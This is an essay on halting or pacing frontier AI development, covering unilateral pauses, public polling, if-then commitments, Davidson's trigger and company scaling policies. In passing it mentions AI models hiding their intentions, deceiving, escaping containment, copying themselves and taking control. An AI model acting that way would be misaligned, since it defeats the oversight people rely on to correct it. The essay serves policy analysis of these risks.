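A treaty may be years away, so the only halt available now may be one that a single company starts. In August 2026, in comments quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Irving argued that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company. He thinks that when the danger is high enough, a company can do better by stopping, because continuing is so risky and its decision to stop makes it easier for others to follow. The AI race would then not be the prisoner's dilemma that people often describe, in which each company does better by continuing no matter what the others do.

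Suppose the risk of catastrophe is c if every company continues, s if one company stops and no others follow, and a if all stop. Stopping then reduces the expected risk if the chance that the others follow is greater than (s − c) ÷ (s − a).

| Situation | c | s | a | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 50% | 52% | 10% | 5% |
| High danger, and the company is unusually careful | 50% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
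| High danger, and the company resumes if nobody follows | 50% | 50.5% | 10% | 1% |
| Low danger | 5% | 7% | 4% | 67% |

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, is most concerned that the careful companies would drop out of the race. SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. Alexander would prefer a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. If that fails, Alexander wants the companies that take alignment seriously to still be in the race, so that they can coordinate and use up their joint lead by slowing down at the last moment, when they can study models on the brink of superintelligence.

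Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that people should prepare for a global pause to fail, but expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help even if it does. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company pause, then resume if others don't join. Staff would move to alignment and product work during the pause. The company would give up much less this way, but if rivals know it will resume unless they join, they may simply wait.

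A company could instead promise to stop once others do. Irving doesn't think that's necessarily easier, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing. Nobody knows how likely rivals are to follow, and the example shows that even a small chance could be enough if the danger is as high as Irving believes.

### Objections to a halt

MIRI accepts that neither the US nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to its treaty. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has since opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Lifland quotes Amodei, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. MIRI replies that leaders would act if they understood the danger. They may, but a plan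 that depends on changing their minds can't guarantee a halt soon. Jurkovic thinks federal action is worth pursuing within six months only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

Others fear that a halt would never end. In the EA Forum's 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Germany's government planned a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, but the moratorium became part of a permanent phase-out. Companies might never be able to resume if they first had to prove that a model was safe, because a model could hide its intentions. Barnett also thought that cheaper training would make a long ban harder to enforce, and that governments might eventually need a worldwide police state to maintain it.

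Grace thinks a pause in AI development is unlikely to become permanent, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. But Germans gave up nuclear power without forgetting about it. AI may differ because, as Barnett pointed out, a country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. That makes a ban less likely to be permanent, unless governments enforce it as harshly as he feared.

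A halt could also drive investors away. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on rapidly growing investment, which would be hard to restart once it stopped. That would leave only the slow improvement of chips. In Gan's models, computing power doubles every six months, so it grows sixteenfold in two years. Historically, the price of computation has halved every two to three years. If computing power grew only at that rate, the same growth would take eight to twelve years, which would be a long delay but not the end of AI. If investors left, the hardware overhang would be smaller, and people who want a halt of several decades might welcome the loss of investment.

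Delay could also cause deaths, if advanced AI would cure diseases. Suppose that superintelligence would immediately prevent all ordinary deaths, which Carlsmith puts at 0.75% of people each year. A ten-year halt would then cause about as many expected deaths among people alive today as a 7.5% risk of extinction. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, the halt would be worth it only if it removed at least three quarters of that risk. At Irving's estimate of 50%, removing the same share would justify a halt of about 50 years.

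Yudkowsky replies in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that delaying these benefits doesn't mean giving them up forever. He and Soares would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds, but they expect that rushing to build them would kill everyone. MIRI's proposed treaty would allow narrow medical AI during the halt.

Some people oppose slowing AI development at any stage. Some of them expect AI to drive most economic growth, so they think stopping it would amount to stopping technology as a whole. *The Pacing of the Frontier* attributes many of these disagreements to different expectations about speed. The letter's opponents want AI to advance quickly, but many don't expect an intelligence explosion and see little need to slow down. If they're right, a promise to slow down only during an explosion would sacrifice almost nothing, because the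 explosion would never come, while a halt now would still sacrifice a lot.

### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a survey of US adults from 17 to 23 February, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. Ortutay and Sanders report a poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October 2026, in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The Hugging Face incident happened between the two polls. The polls offered different answer options, but the results give no sign that the incident greatly changed public opinion.

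Many Americans also support a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults conducted between 30 July and 4 August 2025. In it, 67% favoured a temporary pause, until stronger regulations are in place, on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, while 16% were against and 17% were not sure. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such limits, just under two thirds of US adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Common Dreams reports a September 2026 poll in which more than two thirds of US voters agreed with the Sanders–Casar proposal.

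People can support a pause without sharing MIRI's view of the danger. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026, only 22% of Americans agreed that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence (YouGov, 2026). The main finding of CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

None of these questions gave people a choice between slowing down now and waiting until AI automates research. The Future of Life Institute came closest by asking about an immediate pause, but it didn't offer a later one. Verasight asked about AI that outperforms people at most tasks, so someone who wanted to wait could also have answered yes.

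## Can a slowdown be set off at the right moment?

Saving most of the slowdown for later works only if someone starts it in time. Companies can bind themselves in advance with if-then commitments.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes how a company could set a tripwire, a capability that would require stronger safeguards. In its example, the tripwire is the ability to coach someone with a college education but no deep expertise, given perhaps $50,000 and six months, until they have a substantial chance of releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. If a model can do this, the company promises to release it only in ways that stop even determined users from getting such help, and to store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A company that can't do both shouldn't release or even keep the model, so it would probably have to pause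 development as its models neared the tripwire.

Nobody can test for this capability directly, because that would mean building the weapon. Companies use easier tests, such as biology questions. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when the tests show that the tripwire may be near.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, from 2023, says a company's complete policy should state which capabilities it couldn't handle safely, what protections it relies on, how it will test its models and when it will pause, and should let outsiders check that the company keeps its word. METR thought AI able to automate AI research might justify an indefinite pause, because adequate protection could require major scientific advances. A company with such a policy would be promising the late slowdown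 that people who want to wait have in mind.

Karnofsky, who helped develop these policies, would have preferred to stop sooner. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause on more capable general AI and on the chips and algorithms behind it, possibly for decades. He was less sure about partial pauses. He thought a US law against larger training runs would probably be good, but a poorly enforced executive order that the next government was likely to overturn would be bad. He supported responsible scaling policies as a compromise that people who doubted the danger could also accept. He is married to Anthropic's president and declared a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

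Critics objected that these policies let a company continue until someone shows that its models are dangerous, when it should have to show that they are safe. Defenders replied that a good policy requires a safety argument before each risky step. But that argument often depends on the model having failed tests for dangerous capabilities, which it might have passed with better prompting or tools. Karnofsky accepts that no test can fully rule out a dangerous capability. He and METR also thought voluntary promises would need to be backed by regulation. Both allowed for an escape clause that would let a company continue if less careful rivals were pressing ahead.

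### Davidson's trigger

Davidson applies the idea to AI research. His 2025 proposal sets the danger line at AI that makes software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. He measures this progress by how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls. If that requirement normally halves every year, at the danger line it would halve every four months and so fall eightfold in a year. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without using more computing power for training, but starting from a much more capable model. He thinks AI would probably have to automate over three quarters of research tasks to have this effect.

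Davidson wants companies to stop before they reach that line. Every two months, they would measure their software progress and check whether the last 18 months had brought as much as three years would at the 2020–23 pace. If so, and AI was plausibly the cause, the company would pause unless it already had strong protections. If the cause was unclear, it would pause at least briefly to investigate, using staff surveys and randomised trials. The 18-month window makes a pause less likely to be triggered by a run of luck, but when AI is very likely the cause, a year's worth of progress in six months is enough.

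Because AI's effect could also arrive suddenly, Davidson adds a second warning sign. The company gives each new model a set of research tasks, perhaps ten, and pauses if the model can do enough of them alone to suggest that the danger line may be near.

The protections are demanding. The company's security would have to withstand both a well-resourced state and its own best models. The company would also need controls to prevent a misaligned model from corrupting its successors, and an outside body would have to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

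The 18-month window could be too slow. Suppose the pace of software progress starts at normal and doubles every year. It reaches the danger line of three times normal after about 19 months. But the company doesn't record three years' worth of progress within 18 months until about month 20, when the pace is 3.2 times normal. The six-month test is met after about 15 months, four months before the danger line. The company therefore gets a useful warning only if it is confident early that AI is causing the speedup.

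METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast resembles Davidson's first warning sign, but METR used benchmark scores, which also rise when a company trains its models with more computing power, while Davidson counts only software progress. Cotra's calculation, which assumes that only algorithms speed up, can convert one measure into the other. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year. At twice the normal pace, two normal years of combined growth would happen in one year, an 81-fold increase.

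| Pace of algorithmic progress | Gain from algorithms in a year | Gain from compute in a year | Total gain | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | Normal |
| Twice normal | 9-fold | 3-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 times normal |
| Three times normal | 27-fold | 3-fold | 81-fold | Twice normal |

On these numbers, Davidson's warning sign corresponds to an overall pace of 1.5 times normal, and his danger line to twice normal. METR's central estimate would put Anthropic at about the danger line. But METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true overall pace were 1.3 times normal, which would mean that software was improving only 1.6 times as fast as normal, below Davidson's warning sign.

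The baselines differ too, since METR's starts only in March 2024. If software was already improving faster by then than in 2020–23, METR's figure understates the speedup Davidson would measure.

If METR's central estimate is right, Davidson's rule would probably have required Anthropic to pause unless it had the protections he specifies. Anthropic recommends that all companies at this stage be able to stop even top-tier states from stealing their models, but doesn't guarantee that it will meet this standard itself.

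### What happened to the pledges

*The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces an August 2026 letter in which Senator Sanders quoted AI companies' promises to stop. In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its safety procedures. In 2025, OpenAI said that if capabilities reached a "critical" level, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. Meta said the same year that it would "stop development" if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company couldn't mitigate the risk.

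Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a substantially different one on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed the withdrawal, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky supported the change. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

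Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and it would delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Competition makes stopping hardest when a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. In that case Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

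OpenAI's promise was partly tested in August 2026. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that the company invoked its critical threshold for Astra, then restricted access to the model and took extra precautions, but still planned to release it soon. The pledge requires a halt only until safeguards are strong enough, and OpenAI decides when they are. Under Meta's wording, the company likewise judges whether it can mitigate a risk.

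Companies can also change the threshold. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that someone writing such promises in 2020 might have required a pause once AI showed apparently deceptive behaviour, escaped containment in a toy experiment or acted somewhat like an agent. All of this has since happened without a pause. The argument is made in hindsight, though, and people in 2020 might have chosen the wrong warning signs. Anthropic changed one of its thresholds for a similar reason in October 2024. Early signs that a model could copy itself and adapt no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards, because the company had decided that these abilities weren't yet dangerous enough to need them.

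Even if that was the right decision, outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and revised its current version in April and July 2026. In July it clarified that the threshold isn't met if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is making progress much faster than it would otherwise be. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

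### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Anthropic's current threshold is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the company has models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that it observes or expects capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and at least twice as fast as in the fastest extended period it has seen without such help. For the second condition, AI must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the speedup, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

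On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors in a share sale that it expected to raise roughly $56 billion to $63 billion. Anthropic said this conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold.

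A company that uses forecasts can act before the acceleration appears in its results. Anthropic needed to be able to do this, because it admitted in early November that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much it expects progress to speed up, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

Better access wouldn't necessarily establish when a company crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used private figures from Anthropic's August risk report to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

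Anthropic's policy doesn't require a pause at this point. The company plans ambitious security research, more alignment testing, and outside review of its risk reports. It also wants to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for signs of trouble. These measures could help, but none directly slows AI research. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

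### Pacing without an alarm

Other proposals from 2026 rely less on one company recognising the right moment. People from leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which was public by August. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, who wants a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Another signatory, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%, and would use a slowdown for automated alignment research and outside audits. Samuel Hammond suggests an agreement under the US Defense Production Act that would let companies coordinate delays with some protection from antitrust law.

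Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company wouldn't pace development by itself, and would lose to rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement. A month later, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One was a waiting period for significantly more capable models, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

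Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company also delayed its next model's pre-training, the main early stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

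A waiting period works without anyone having to decide that AI research is now automated. A 14-day wait lengthens each round by at most about 8% if a company produces a better model every six months, and by at most nearly half if it produces one every month. In practice the effect is smaller, because people and older models keep doing research during the wait. The company must still decide which models are new enough to count. Gan's modelling also suggests that a leader who waits alone could let a less careful rival catch up.

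Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long these measures would delay AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research would continue.

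These are all medians from wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Häggström supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of models before it can no longer stop them from taking control. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the six waits would add only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay unconditionally, whatever its rivals do. Lifland also wants a longer wait,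 but sees value in practising with a short one.

The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain capabilities without better safeguards. Lifland still thinks governments should have the power to block models, but expects disputes over when to use it because the science of risk assessment is immature.

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Rivals would share this if-then commitment, so no company would have to stop alone.

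Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it to measure progress would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. That training can improve a model's skills without improving its predictions of text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at AI research.
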